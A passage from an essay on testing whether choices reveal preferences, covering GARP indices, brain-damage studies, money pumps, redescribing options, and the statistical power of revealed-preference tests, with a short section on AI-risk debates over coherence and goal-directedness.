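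Changing tastes can explain any failure, because a chooser with new tastes for every purchase could produce any list at all. The explanation therefore needs evidence of its own. If the chooser's tastes changed once, then the purchases before and after the change should each pass separately. If its tastes vary with the weather, as when someone prefers an umbrella to a bicycle only in the rain, then the contradictions should appear between wet days and dry days. Echenique and colleagues looked for a pattern like this in supermarket data, comparing households' purchases in peak and off-peak seasons, and found no sign that these comparisons produced worse contradictions. Dean describes a measure that counts how many different rankings a list needs. Bob needs two. If a list of ten purchases needed nearly ten, there would be little point in saying that the chooser had any of them. (An economist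 can also remove a failure by redescribing the goods, for example by treating an umbrella in the rain as a different good from an umbrella in the sun.)

Errors in prices are easier to check. Echenique and colleagues had two years of grocery purchases by 494 households, and 396 of them violated GARP at some point. Their money pump indices centred on 6 percent of spending on food, or about $12.80 a month. The dataset records shelf prices, which can differ from what people pay at the till. The team calculated how large an index such errors could produce and could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. This is weaker evidence of rationality than it may seem, because their method errs towards accepting price errors as the explanation. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the prices, so price errors can't explain violations. They are also a poor explanation for the inconsistent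 shopper, whose contradiction disappears only if the recorded difference between the price of apples and the price of oranges was wrong by a dollar or more on at least one of the days.

A chooser may also fail a revealed-preference test because it doesn't want more of the goods. An experimenter can check this by repeatedly offering a bundle of fruit alongside a smaller one. A chooser that wants more fruit will take the larger bundle, and one that takes the smaller bundle half the time probably doesn't care how much fruit it gets. This explains the failure, but it gives little support to the claim that the chooser has preferences about fruit.

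Paweł Dziewulski has shown that the CCEI can be read as measuring how poorly a chooser tells similar bundles apart. If this kind of inattention causes the contradictions, they should mostly involve bundles that are close in value, and they should become rarer when the experimenter makes the differences larger or easier to see. If a chooser contradicts itself just as often when one option is much better than another, the contradictions need some other explanation.

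The remaining explanation for a failure is a mistake. Someone who meant to press the left button and pressed the right has preferences but can fail the test. The Houtman-Maks index can identify a single slip in a long list, because the other choices are consistent once that one is dropped. If mistakes are more frequent, the experimenter has to offer the same choices many times to tell mistakes from the lack of a ranking. If the chooser usually picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, with occasional lapses, it has a ranking and makes errors. If it usually picks A over B and B over C but picks C over A every time, carelessness doesn't explain the cycle. Few studies of budget choices repeat the same budget often enough to tell, but researchers have done this with people who have brain damage.

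### Inconsistency after brain damage

Neural activity in the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region at the lower middle of the front of the brain, tracks how much a person values an option. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested whether people need this region to choose consistently. They used a method from experimental economics to measure how far the choices of people with damage there departed from utility theory. According to *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, the patients violated GARP more often than people without such damage. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (2012), by some of the same researchers, reports that patients with this damage made choices between real foods that were not consistent with maximizing subjective value.

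Healthy people also fail GARP, so the comparison group makes this stronger evidence of impairment than a failure alone. But the comparison doesn't show what the damage impaired. Patients might have lost their rankings, or their rankings might fluctuate more from one choice to the next.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tried to separate these possibilities in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate bar brands and gambles. In one part of the experiment, they saw every pair of 10 or 11 items once. The ventromedial patients made cyclical choices 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for healthy people. The higher rate fits the earlier research, but the difference was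 only just significant, and the rate for patients with damage elsewhere was 9.1 percent.

In the other part, participants chose between every pair of five items 15 times. Yu and colleagues compared the results with a model in which each choice follows some complete and transitive ranking, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next. Under this model, for example, someone who picks A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The ventromedial patients did not significantly violate the model in any of their 39 tests, one for each patient and category. Healthy people violated it in 5 of 60 tests. The team concluded that the patients' preferences were more variable than other people's but still transitive.

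The result is good evidence against a fixed loop, in which a patient reliably prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is much weaker evidence that every patient has rankings, because someone who tosses a coin for each choice also satisfies the model. She picks each item in a pair half the time, just as she would if she drew a new ranking at random before each choice. So the percentages matter too. One patient picked one artwork over each of the others at least 93 percent of the time, which looks like a preference. Another patient's percentages for the ten pairs of artworks all fell between 53 and 73, fairly close to a coin toss. On the dispositional reading, the first patient clearly has a preference among the artworks and the second has at most a weak one, although both passed the same test.

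### Exploiting an inconsistent chooser

Economists and philosophers often argue that a chooser with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She starts with an orange. A trader swaps it for an apple, the apple for a pear, and the pear for an orange, charging a cent each time. She is back to an orange and has lost three cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chadwick and colleagues showing that people can build money pumps like this against language models with intransitive preferences.

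The money-pump argument gives a chooser that wants money a reason to avoid loops, but a failed GARP test doesn't show that anyone could pump it for money. The trader has to know what the chooser will do, and the contradiction has to recur. Someone who slipped once, or whose tastes have since changed, may not repeat the choices the trader is counting on. She may also notice what is happening and stop trading. In the supermarket study, the trader would need to buy last month's groceries at last month's prices and sell them to the same household today. Echenique and colleagues call this trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent people out of markets.

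A trader who could move goods between days like this would also profit from consistent people. Polisson and Quah describe a shopper who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. She passes GARP, and she might have a good reason for her choices, such as a holiday at which she wants more food even though it costs more. But the trader who makes $2 from the inconsistent shopper could also make $2 from her, by losing $2 on the ordinary bundle and gaining $4 on the holiday one. Being able to profit from a shopper therefore doesn't show that she is inconsistent, and the money pump index counts such profits only when the purchases form a loop.

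A chooser can also lose money in this way without having any preferences. A program that accepts every trade will pay a cent each time until it has nothing left. An owner who wanted the money would be worse off. The program itself is worse off only if it wanted to keep the money, and accepting every trade is no evidence that it did.

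## How redescribing the options can make any choices consistent

Every test so far has treated an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday as the same good. A shopper's receipts don't establish that they are the same, and an economist who counts them as different goods can make any list of purchases pass GARP.

The inconsistent shopper failed the test because each day she could have bought the other day's bundle for a dollar less. Suppose we instead count four goods: Monday apples, Monday oranges, Tuesday apples and Tuesday oranges. Shops sell no Tuesday fruit on Monday and no Monday fruit on Tuesday, so she could never have bought one day's bundle on the other day. Neither bundle is then revealed preferred to the other, so her choices are consistent.

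It is easy to write down a utility function that fits. Apples cost $1 and oranges $2 on Monday, and the prices swapped on Tuesday, so let

U = Monday apples + 2 × Monday oranges + 2 × Tuesday apples + Tuesday oranges.

We can define the utility of anything she could buy on Monday as its cost that day. She spent her whole $8, so nothing she could afford had higher utility. The same goes for Tuesday. This works for any list of purchases on any number of dates, if we define the utility of a bundle on date t as its cost at date t's prices.

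Non-satiation rules out constant utility, but not this function, which goes up with every extra piece of fruit on either day. However, the function doesn't cover Wednesday's choices, because Wednesday's apples count as another good. The shopper passes the test, but we can't use the function to predict anything she will do next.

We can't forbid all redescription, because it is sometimes right. An umbrella in the rain, for example, is a different option from an umbrella in the sun. But it is hard to say which differences between options should count.

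### Choices that depend on the menu

The best-known examples come from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest would like the last apple in the fruit basket, but she takes nothing, out of politeness. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken the first one. She chooses nothing over that apple in one case and that apple over nothing in the other, which violates the weak axiom and Richter's congruence axiom, but she is not confused.

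Another of Sen's characters, at a college tea party, always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. He takes the small slice when the only other is medium, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one.

Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. I think the dinner guest example shows this. Someone with no manners who picks at random could make the same two choices, so we couldn't distinguish the two people by their choices alone.

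Menus can also matter because of what the chooser learns from them. In an example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa from 1957, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers steak and chicken, but orders steak when frog's legs are on the menu too. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he takes them as a sign that the cook is skilled and the steak will therefore be good.

One response to these cases is to redescribe the options. The guest is then choosing between "nothing", "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left". She ranks an apple when another is left first, nothing second and the last apple third, which is a consistent ranking. The alternative is to keep the original description, which treats the last apple as the same option as any other apple. On that description she breaks the axiom, so not every sensible chooser satisfies it.

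Both responses have drawbacks. If we accept the violation, failing the test is no longer strong evidence that a chooser lacks preferences. If we redescribe the options, some of the new options can never appear on the same menu, since a basket can't hold exactly one apple and exactly two at once. If we go further and make the menu part of every option, no option ever appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict, just as with the dated fruit.

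### Broome's restriction and the judgement it needs

The philosopher John Broome calls this the emptiness problem. His example is Maurice, who chooses staying at home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. These choices form a cycle if staying at home counts as one option. But Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward when he could have gone mountaineering, though not when he could have gone to Rome. Splitting "home" into two options removes the cycle, and his ranking from highest to lowest becomes home (when the alternative was Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (when the alternative was mountaineering).

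*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs two rules Broome offers to stop redescription from making any choices consistent. The first counts two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people divide options as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between options whose differences don't justify a preference. Either rule deals with the dated fruit, since the date alone is no reason to prefer Monday's apple to Tuesday's.

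The objection is that somebody has to decide what justifies a preference. Whether Maurice is consistent depends on whether the wish not to look like a coward is a good reason, so two economists who disagree about that can reach opposite results from the same record of his choices. Samuelson wanted a theory that depended only on observable choices, but this rule requires a theory of good reasons before the test can start. The rule is even harder to apply to the roundworm. Food on the left of a dish differs from the same food on the right, but it's unclear what it would mean for that difference to justify a worm's preference.

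Broome knew that his rule had this consequence and used it to argue against the moderate Humean, a follower of David Hume who thinks that no preference is irrational in itself and that reason only requires preferences to be consistent with each other. *Can a Humean be Moderate?* (Broome 1993) concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". She needs a rule about which differences between options matter, because without one consistency forbids nothing, but such a rule makes some preferences irrational in themselves.

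In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) tries to avoid this by leaving the decision to Maurice. We ask him whether he cares that home was the alternative to mountaineering, and whether he would rank "home when Rome was the alternative" above mountaineering. If he does, his choices are fine. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about the difference, he is irrational. This removes the economist's values from the test, but the test now depends on Maurice's answer to a question about a choice he could never face.

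Mamou objects that the question also misses some people. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her reason is as good as Maurice's, but she has no special feeling about staying at home instead of mountaineering, so she fails Dreier's test. We would have to ask her about every pairing. Mamou thinks decision theory takes a description of the options as given, assuming it includes everything the chooser cares about, and leaves the choice of description to a separate theory. I agree that the theorems work this way, but this doesn't help someone who has only a list of choices and wants to know whether there are preferences behind it.

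### How many rankings it takes to fit anything

Instead of splitting the options, we could give the chooser several rankings and let different ones apply on different occasions. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) suppose that we know what someone picks from every possible menu drawn from a set of N options. They work out the smallest number of rankings such that each pick is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them. Someone whose choices are consistent in the ordinary sense needs only one ranking.

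With N options, N rankings are enough to explain any choices, because each option can have a ranking that puts it first. N − 1 are also always enough. Suppose b is an option that the chooser doesn't pick from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the chooser picks something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If the chooser picks b, the menu can't be the full one, so at least one option is missing. The ranking with a missing option at the top explains this choice, because b is the highest-ranked option left on the menu.

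With ten options there are 1,023 possible menus, and nine rankings can account for any pattern of picks from all of them. A large number of rankings therefore explains nothing, because the same number would have fitted just as well if every pick had been different, and we only find out which ranking applied after seeing the pick. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. A chooser with many options who needs only two or three rankings is therefore unusual.

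Luce and Raiffa's customer needs two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, which matches the intuitive story. The match is worse for the man who takes the second-largest slice. For N slices, he needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up. With four slices, numbered from smallest to largest, the rankings 3, 4, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 4, 3 (best to worst) together fit all his choices. Neither ranking corresponds to liking cake or to not wanting to look greedy.

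A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale needs far more rankings to explain her choices. With 10,000 possible candidates she needs more than 9,400, although her rule takes one sentence to state. The number of rankings is therefore only a rough guide to whether someone's choices make sense, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is crude. They suggest that two opposed motives, which she balances in every choice, would explain her behavior better than thousands of motives that each determine some of her choices.

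Models in which several motives act at once have a similar problem. According to *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, five motives per mistake are generally enough to account for a person's choices, under one assumption about how the motives combine. Fifty motives would then account for the choices of someone who makes ten mistakes, but a model with that many motives doesn't explain much.

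Kalai and colleagues don't offer this method as a substitute for finding out what people care about. They agree with Sen that if a motive is missing from the description, we should correct the description. They add that we should do so whether or not the choices violate the axiom, since choices can satisfy it even under a bad description.

### Utility over whole histories of the world

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have had the same dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about those risks, argued that we should expect highly optimized agents to look as if they maximize expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He reasoned that an agent that didn't would waste resources, as in the money pump, and that enough optimization would remove such waste. Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour maximizes the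 expected value of some utility function, such as one that gives the highest utility to the complete histories of the world in which the agent does what it actually does.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, illustrates this with an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the options are places, the agent has a cyclical preference and has wasted $150, but if the options are whole histories, it may prefer histories in which it travels in a circle.

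An obvious reply is that we should only allow preferences about the state of the world at a given moment. Ngo has two answers. One is that this rules out perfectly reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world shows whether that has happened. The other is that the traveller never returns to quite the same state. By the time it is back in San Francisco it is older and has new memories, so a sufficiently fine description of states makes the cycle disappear again. Ngo concludes that we can only call behaviour coherent relative to the features of the world that humans consider important. (He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, though he stood by the broad point.)

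Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it leaves out simplicity. He proposes that a goal is worth ascribing to a system only if it gives us a shorter way to predict what the system does than a mechanical description would. We could say that a robot that just twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards each twitch. But describing only the twitches is shorter, because the function has to include that description and we would also need instructions for maximizing it. By contrast, for a good chess program, "it will try to win" is far shorter than an account of its circuits.

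Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. On her view, coherence depends on how well the agent's behaviour fits its internal preferences. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, which looks like a money pump. If she wanted to see Paris, nobody has exploited her, but if she didn't want the trip, the same flights are a waste. On this mentalist view, a record of behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is coherent.

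A third reply is that if training rewards agents for their results, it is unlikely to produce one that prefers going in circles, because such an agent would score badly. This seems right to me, and it is a good reason to expect AI systems trained this way to care about outcomes. But it depends on a fact about training that doesn't follow from the theorems about utility.

### Fixing the description before seeing the choices

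A pass is informative only if the economist specifies the goods, and assumes that the chooser wants more of them, before looking at the data. If she could define the goods afterward, she could count the same fruit on different dates as different goods, and any choices would pass.

She also has to fix the prices in advance, because adding a hidden cost lets her do anything she can do by splitting a good. Instead of calling the last apple a different good, she could say that taking it costs $2 in embarrassment. If she can choose the hidden costs after seeing what the guest took, she can make any choice look like the best one available.

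These are assumptions about the chooser, and they may be wrong. If the choices fail the test, the economist may have chosen the wrong goods and can reasonably try others, but the new description has to be tested on new choices. If the dinner guest cares about not taking the last one, she should also leave the last slice of cake, and she should take the last apple when she is eating alone. Describing Monday's apples as different from Tuesday's yields no such predictions, so no later choice could support it.

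Limiting how complicated the explanation can be also helps. The function for dated fruit needs a new pair of numbers for every shopping trip, so it is about as long as the list of purchases it is supposed to explain. Afriat's function has a milder version of this problem because it gains a new expression with every purchase, even when the goods are fixed in advance. The rule "multiply oranges by apples" stays the same length however often the shopper goes to the market. If that rule fitted a thousand of her trips, it would be much better evidence of a settled taste for fruit than passing GARP alone.

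## How often a chooser with no preferences passes

Fixing the goods and prices in advance stops an economist from arranging a pass, but a chooser can still pass by luck. Suppose a program tosses a coin whenever someone offers it two options. It has no settled tendency to choose anything, but its choices will sometimes fit a ranking. A pass is good evidence of preferences only if a chooser like this would probably have failed. A test's power is the probability that a chooser without consistent preferences fails it. To calculate power, economists have to assume how such a chooser behaves, and most of their disagreement is about that assumption.

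### Small menus

An experimenter offers every pair from three options, A, B and C, to a program that chooses by flipping a fair coin. Its three choices can turn out in eight equally likely ways. Six fit a ranking, one for each order of the three options. The other two are loops, in which the program chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. The program therefore passes 75 percent of the time.

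A list of n options contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the chooser must pick one option from each pair, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of choices. Each of the n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings matches a different pattern, so the program's chance of passing is n!/2^(n(n − 1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Rankings | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
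| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

A transitivity test with three options therefore tells us very little. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that a chooser has stable preferences, and so always passes, or that it tosses coins. After a pass with three options, the probability that it has preferences should go up from 50 to 57 percent. After a pass with six options it should go up to 98 percent. (These figures compare only two kinds of chooser. A program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet also passes every time, however long the list.)

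Three options are also too few to tell a careless chooser from one with no preferences. Someone who ranks A above B above C but picks the wrong option one time in five passes 84 percent of the time, not much more often than someone who flips a coin.

For the same number of choices, one long list of options makes a stricter test than several short ones. With fifteen choices, an experimenter could run five separate tests of three options each, and the program would pass all five 24 percent of the time. If the experimenter instead used the fifteen choices to offer every pair from six options, the program would pass 2.2 percent of the time, because each choice can contradict more of the others.

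### Two budget lines

For budgets, the usual chooser without preferences is the random chooser, a simulated shopper that picks a point on each budget line, with every point equally likely. Suppose it has $8 a day, and apples cost $1 and oranges $2 on Monday, with the prices swapped on Tuesday. Its budget line runs from 8 apples to 4 oranges on Monday and from 4 apples to 8 oranges on Tuesday. The two lines cross at 2⅔ of each fruit.

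The random chooser violates GARP only if it could have afforded Monday's bundle on Tuesday and Tuesday's bundle on Monday. Monday's bundle is affordable on Tuesday if it has at most 2⅔ apples. The chooser is equally likely to pick any number of apples from 0 to 8 on Monday, so this happens one time in three. By the same calculation with oranges, Tuesday's bundle is affordable on Monday one time in three. The two picks are independent, so the random chooser fails one time in nine and passes 89 percent of the time. If the economist accepts any CCEI of 0.95 or more, the random chooser passes 91 percent of the time.

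More shopping trips make a random chooser less likely to pass, but the number needed to make passing unlikely depends on whether the budgets overlap. Suppose the random chooser makes ten pairs of trips like these, each pair for two new goods, so that its choices in one pair can't contradict its choices in another. It passes all ten with probability (8/9)¹⁰, or about 31 percent. Its chance of passing would fall below 5 percent only after 26 pairs, or 52 trips.

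An experimenter could make failure more likely by choosing two days with similar prices. If one fruit costs $1 and the other $1.10, and the prices swap the next day, the random chooser fails 23 percent of the time. But the failures are all slight. The lowest possible CCEI is 0.91, for a shopper who spends everything on the more expensive fruit both days, so everyone would pass in a study with a cutoff of 0.90.

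If the budget lines never cross, nobody can fail even the exact test. A shopper who has $8 on Monday and $10 on Tuesday, at the same prices, couldn't have afforded Tuesday's bundle on Monday, whatever she spent the $10 on. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) cites a warning by Blundell, Browning and Crawford that tests on annual household data can be very weak, because incomes grow over time while relative prices stay fairly stable.

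### Becker's consumer and Bronars's index

The random chooser comes from a 1962 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who used it as a model of irrational behaviour. The average of many random picks is close to the middle of each budget line, which is 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday. The consistent shopper bought exactly these amounts, so a crowd of random choosers can pass a test on its average purchases even though some of its members fail.

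Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned Becker's consumer into a measure of power. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the prices and the amounts of money from the study itself.
2. For each budget, divide the money among the goods at random, so that every division is equally likely. With two goods, a random number between 0 and 1 gives the share spent on the first.
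3. Divide the spending on each good by its price to get a bundle.
4. Run GARP on the simulated list of purchases.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The fraction of simulated lists that fail is the power.

With more than two goods, drawing a random number for each good and dividing each by the total in the second step would produce too many nearly equal divisions. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, fixes this by replacing each number with minus its logarithm before dividing.

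Andreoni and colleagues applied Bronars's method to two experiments. In one, 142 people made eight decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and a stranger. The experimenters varied how much a token was worth to each of them, which set the prices of keeping and giving. In the other, people traded off larger prizes against better chances of winning. Random choosers failed GARP 75 percent of the time on the sharing budgets and 91 percent of the time on the gambling budgets. Among the participants, 9 percent failed in the first experiment and 44 percent in the second. So the sharing experiment is decent evidence that people don't divide tokens at random. If we start out thinking that stable preferences and random choice are equally likely, a pass on the sharing budgets raises the probability of preferences to 80 percent, compared with 53 percent for a pass on the two fruit budgets.

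Overlap between budgets accounts for much of the difference in how often random choosers fail. They fail more often on the eight sharing budgets than on the twenty budgets in the ten separate pairs of fruit trips. Hjertstrand found that 94 percent of random choosers fail a version of the sharing experiment with eleven budgets.

The power also depends on how much inconsistency the researchers allow. On the eight sharing budgets, 41 percent of random choosers have a CCEI of at least 0.95, and 54 percent have one of at least 0.90. A cutoff that works in one study may be useless in another. According to *Are consumers rational?*, one team adopted 0.90 because most of the random choosers simulated on its own budgets scored lower, but most random choosers on the sharing budgets would have passed.

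### The budgets near a person's actual choices

Critics of Bronars's method object that uniformly random choice is too easy to detect. Someone without consistent preferences may still have a habit, such as splitting things roughly equally, that always leads her to bundles far from where the budgets cross. She could then pass a test that nearly every random chooser fails. Hjertstrand notes that economists have kept using the method anyway, partly because, as Varian observed, there are few other models of irrational choice that require only data on prices and purchases.

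Bronars proposed two variants. In one, the random divisions cluster more closely around equal shares, and in the other they centre on the shares that people chose. The variants lower the power on the sharing budgets from 75 percent to 59 and 44 percent, respectively.

Andreoni and colleagues build their alternative to rational choice from the data, by shuffling people's purchases. Suppose two shoppers face the fruit budgets. One likes oranges and buys 2 apples and 3 oranges on Monday, then 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday. The other likes apples and buys 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, then 3 apples and 2 oranges on Tuesday. Both pass. The method then creates simulated shoppers by drawing each day's purchase at random from the two people. On average, one in four gets the first shopper's Monday purchase and the second shopper's Tuesday purchase, and fails because these are the same purchases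 the inconsistent shopper made.

If both shoppers had bought mostly the cheaper fruit each day, say 4 and 2 for one and 6 and 1 for the other, no combination would fail. Bronars's method gives a power of 11 percent in both cases because the budgets are identical. The shuffled power is 25 percent in the first case and zero in the second, because only the first pair of shoppers chose bundles near enough to the crossing for a combination to fail.

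In the real experiments, shuffled choices failed 77 percent of the time for sharing and 75 percent for gambling, so the gambling experiment's apparent advantage disappeared. But shuffling can exaggerate a test's power because it combines the choices of generous and selfish people into one simulated person, who may be more erratic than any real person. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also drew each simulated choice mostly from people who had chosen similarly on the other budgets. The more similar they required these people to be, the fewer simulated people failed, until the failure rates fell to those of the real subjects, 9 percent for sharing and 44 percent for gambling. They found no principled way to decide how much similarity to require.

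They also propose an index that doesn't need a model of irrational choice. The CCEI shrinks budgets, whereas this index measures how much the budgets of someone who passes must grow before her choices contradict each other. Each of the consistent shopper's $8 bundles would have cost $10 on the other day, so her budgets would have to grow by more than 25 percent. Someone whose choices would contradict each other if her budgets grew by only 1 percent has passed a much more demanding test.

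Andreoni and colleagues suggest using the same tolerance in both directions, so an economist who forgives a 5 percent shortfall should also require that a 5 percent expansion produce a contradiction. By that standard, 82 percent of the people in the sharing experiment either passed a demanding test or narrowly failed one, 2 percent failed badly, and 16 percent passed a test that wasn't demanding enough to mean much.

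Even these measures can disagree about a single person. In the sharing experiment, 28 percent of people always kept every token. Some of the budgets cross at exactly that choice, so an index based on distance from the crossings gives these people's test the highest score for difficulty. But if an economist adds small random errors to their choices, they still rarely fail, which suggests that the test was easy. It is hard to design a demanding test for someone who always keeps everything.

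### Partly random choice

It is more plausible that a person spends some of her money carelessly than that she spends all of it at random. Hjertstrand models this by mixing her actual choices with random ones. If λ is the fraction of money that she spends at random, the simulated share of spending on each good is

(1 − λ) × her actual share + λ × a random share.

The simulated choices match the person's actual record when λ is 0 and those of Bronars's random chooser when λ is 1. The economist raises λ in small steps and calculates at each step how often the simulated choices fail the test.

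The consistent shopper, for example, spends half her money on each fruit. She would fail the test only if she spent less than a third of her money on the cheaper fruit on both days. If she spends less than a third of her money at random and splits the rest evenly, this can't happen, so the test has zero power. Her chance of failing is one in 36 if she spends half her money at random, and one in nine if she spends all of it at random.

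Hjertstrand applied the method to the people who passed GARP in the eight-choice sharing experiment and to 76 people in a similar experiment with fifty choices. Most people in the second experiment violated GARP, so he first shrank each person's budgets by their CCEI. The table shows the average power.

| Fraction of money spent at random | 8 choices | 50 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12.1% | 41.1% |
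| 20% | 12.4% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 80.0% |
| 100% | 74.3% | 98.5% |

So a person who allocates half her tokens at random would usually pass the eight-choice test, although it detects three quarters of fully random choosers. These figures are averages, and power differed greatly between people. When 20 percent of the spending was random, the test had no power for at least half of the people who made eight choices, because their actual choices were too far from any crossing.

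Hjertstrand doesn't say how large λ has to be before someone counts as irrational. The threshold matters for the dispositional reading, because we don't want the test to reject a person who spends 10 percent of her money carelessly and surely has preferences about the goods, but we do want it to detect that someone who spends 90 percent carelessly has very weak preferences at best.

### Predictive success

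When almost everyone in a study passes, the theory may be right or the test may be too easy. To distinguish these possibilities, *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) uses the economist Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which is the fraction of real people who pass minus the fraction of random choosers who pass.

A score near 1 means that nearly all the people pass and nearly all the random choosers fail. A score of zero means that people do no better than chance, and a negative score means they do worse. If the budgets never cross, all the people and all the random choosers pass, so the score is zero. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large, nationally representative survey of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs.

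The figures that Andreoni and colleagues report allow the same calculation for their two experiments.

| Experiment | What counts as a pass | People who pass | Random choosers who pass | Predictive success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing | No violation | 91% | 25% | 0.66 |
| Gambling | No violation | 56% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Sharing | CCEI of at least 0.95 | 98% | 41% | 0.57 |
| Gambling | CCEI of at least 0.95 | 86% | 20% | 0.66 |

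The theory does better in the sharing experiment than in the gambling experiment if we count every violation. The order reverses if we ignore small violations, because many people's violations in the gambling experiment were small, while the random choosers' were mostly large. So the measure improves on a bare pass rate, but it still depends on the choice of cutoff and random chooser.

The measure also describes the study as a whole. If 91 percent of people and 25 percent of random choosers pass, we can't use it to tell whether a particular person passed by chance.

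### Randomness as the null hypothesis

*Are consumers rational?* proposes a test for individuals that starts from the assumption that a person chooses at random. Researchers give up that assumption only if her choices fit a utility function much better than random choices probably would. In the usual test, they start by assuming that she maximizes utility and give that up only if her choices contradict it.

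In this test, a random consumer picks the proportions of the goods without looking at the prices. She might pick 2 apples for every orange one day and 1 apple for every 2 oranges the next. The test doesn't assume that all proportions are equally likely, only that she draws them from the same distribution every time. Chance alone then determines which proportions go with which prices. The economist can therefore keep the budgets fixed, reassign the proportions among them in every possible way, and calculate the CCEI of each rearranged list. If very few rearrangements have a CCEI as high as the real list's, the person probably wasn't choosing at random.

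If we swap the consistent shopper's proportions, she buys 1.6 apples and 3.2 oranges on Monday instead of 4 and 2, and 3.2 apples and 1.6 oranges on Tuesday instead of 2 and 4. That list fails, with a CCEI of 0.8, while the real list scores 1. Since these are the only two arrangements, a random consumer would produce the better one half the time, so two purchases are never enough to reject randomness. With four purchases there are 24 arrangements, so the lowest possible probability is about 4 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold.

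The test becomes more powerful with more purchases. One example in the paper has nine purchases that violate GARP slightly, with a CCEI of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible arrangements, 2.49 percent score at least that high, so an economist would reject randomness at the 5 percent level but not the 1 percent level. In simulations with two goods and nearly perfect maximizers, the test rejected randomness at the 5 percent level 22 percent of the time with eight purchases, 63 percent with ten, and practically always with fourteen. It needed fewer purchases when there were more goods.

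The results for real people differ sharply between the laboratory and the supermarket. In the sharing experiment with fifty choices, the test rejected randomness at the 1 percent level for 72 percent of people, and in a version with two recipients it did so for 83 percent. Among the 494 households in the grocery data, it did so for only 10 percent, although the median household's CCEI was 0.97. Most of these households scored well on budgets where a random consumer would often have scored well too. We therefore can't rule out that they shop at random, though the data don't show that they do.

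The researchers then tested the grocery data against a stricter theory, in which an extra dollar for other things is always worth the same to the household. The median CCEI dropped to 0.84, but the share of households for which they could reject random choice at the 1 percent level rose from 10 to 24 percent. Random choices fit the stricter theory much worse than the looser one, so a moderate fit to the stricter theory is better evidence than a near-perfect fit to the looser one.

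The result depends on what counts as random. Suppose someone buys equal numbers of left and right gloves, whatever they cost. Rearranging her proportions changes nothing, so the test can never distinguish her from a random consumer, even though her preferences are clear. The paper excludes tastes like hers from its alternative hypothesis for this reason. An economist could define a random consumer as one who picks random shares of spending, as Becker did. The test could then distinguish the glove buyer, because her shares change with the prices. But a shopper who ranks baskets by multiplying the number of oranges by the number of apples always spends half her money on each fruit, so she would look random.

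The paper's other example is a couple who buy cereal and milk. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, Bob always buys two units of milk for each unit of cereal, and which of them shops each week is random. The household meets the definition of a random consumer, though neither Ann nor Bob chooses at random in the shop.

### How many observations are enough

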